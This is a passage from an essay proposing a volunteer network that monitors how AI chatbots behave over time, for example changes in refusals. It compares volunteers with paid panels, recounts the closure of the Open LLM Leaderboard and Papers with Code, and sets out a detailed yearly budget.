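With professionals doing this work, volunteers are unnecessary for some kinds of testing. Nobody should ask a patients' group to test whether a model can break into a computer network. A hundred volunteers would also add little to the hourly change checks, beyond independently confirming alarms.

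Professionals are less well placed to find out what different people receive from a chatbot. Most of their published results come from an API, and from questions that test ability. They could, however, hire a panel of users. If 100 people each spent an hour a month pasting 40 questions into an app and saving the replies, the panel would cost $18,000 a year at $15 an hour, which a foundation could easily afford. A paid panel might even be more punctual than volunteers.

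The panel would also stop when its grant did. Its members would have no particular reason to choose the questions or argue about the results, whereas the residents of Odaka decide for themselves what to measure. Volunteers can also publish without asking a company's lawyers, because they never needed its confidential information. The strongest arrangement would probably have volunteers collect the models' replies and professionals check the statistics, much as the UN committee used Safecast's readings to cross-check official ones.

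### AI leaderboards that closed

Long-running test series are rare in AI. DailyBench ended after 40 days because of its cost, but larger, well-funded projects have also ended.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard from 2023 to March 2025 and tested more than 13,000 models on it. It replaced the questions in 2024 because they had become too easy. Its staff said they closed the leaderboard because the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and the ranking could encourage developers to improve the wrong things.

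A network that tracks behaviour is less exposed to this problem. A mathematics question can't distinguish good models from better ones once they can all solve it, but the network can use a question about whether two medicines interact to detect changes in refusals for as long as people ask it. The network would still have to retire questions as medicines and habits changed.

Papers with Code closed for a different reason. Volunteers and automatic tools had used the site for years to record which AI systems scored best on thousands of tests. Meta, which had owned the site since 2019, shut it down in July 2025 and redirected visitors elsewhere. Hugging Face started a partial replacement, and the data's open licence allowed other people to rebuild some of the tables. This closely resembles Yahoo's removal of the NetRad site, except that copies of the AI data were easier to find.

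### A yearly budget

A small AI-monitoring network would be cheap to run if nobody were paid. Suppose it monitors 20 endpoints through APIs and has 100 volunteers who test chatbot apps once a month. It checks each endpoint hourly with the border-input method, which Chauvin and colleagues estimated would cost $2.20 a year per endpoint. Once a month it also sends each endpoint 700 questions, about the number needed to tell a 10% refusal rate from a 15% one.

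That makes 168,000 replies a year. With 100 tokens in each question and 400 in each reply, the network would send 16.8 million tokens and receive 67.2 million. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4.1, the model used for the $2.20 estimate, was $2 per million tokens sent and $8 per million received. At that price, the bill would be about $571. ChatGPT's standard paid plan costs $20 a month, and the network would pay for 20 accounts so that volunteers without a subscription could test the paid service. The costs of the computer, the server and the coordinator's time are rough estimates.

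| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly change checks | 20 endpoints × $2.20 | $44 |
| Monthly questions through APIs | 168,000 replies | $571 |
| Computer for the judge and reference model | $2,000 spread over four years | $500 |
| Paid chatbot accounts | 20 × $20 × 12 months | $4,800 |
| Server, web address and backups | $25 × 12 months | $300 |
| Half-time coordinator | 1,040 hours × $35 | $36,400 |
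| **Total** | | **$42,615** |

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones can cost several times as much per reply, partly because they produce many extra tokens while reasoning. But even if the API bills were five times higher, the total cost would rise by only about 6%. The coordinator accounts for 85% of that total. This person would train newcomers, check odd uploads, answer companies' objections and keep the software running, the jobs Safecast has found hardest to cover with volunteers.

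Without a coordinator, the network would need $6,215 a year. The $10,785 that Safecast raised on GlobalGiving would cover that for about 20 months, but it would pay the coordinator for less than four months. If the network copied CRIIRAD and charged members $30 a year, it would need about 1,420 members to cover the full budget.

The network should probably refuse free API credits from AI companies. They would save it at most $615 a year at these prices, and critics could point out that it accepts gifts from the companies it measures. It could reasonably take a foundation grant to pay the coordinator, as long as it named the funder on its front page, let no funder see results before the public, and kept enough in reserve to run the automatic checks for a year or two after the grant ended.
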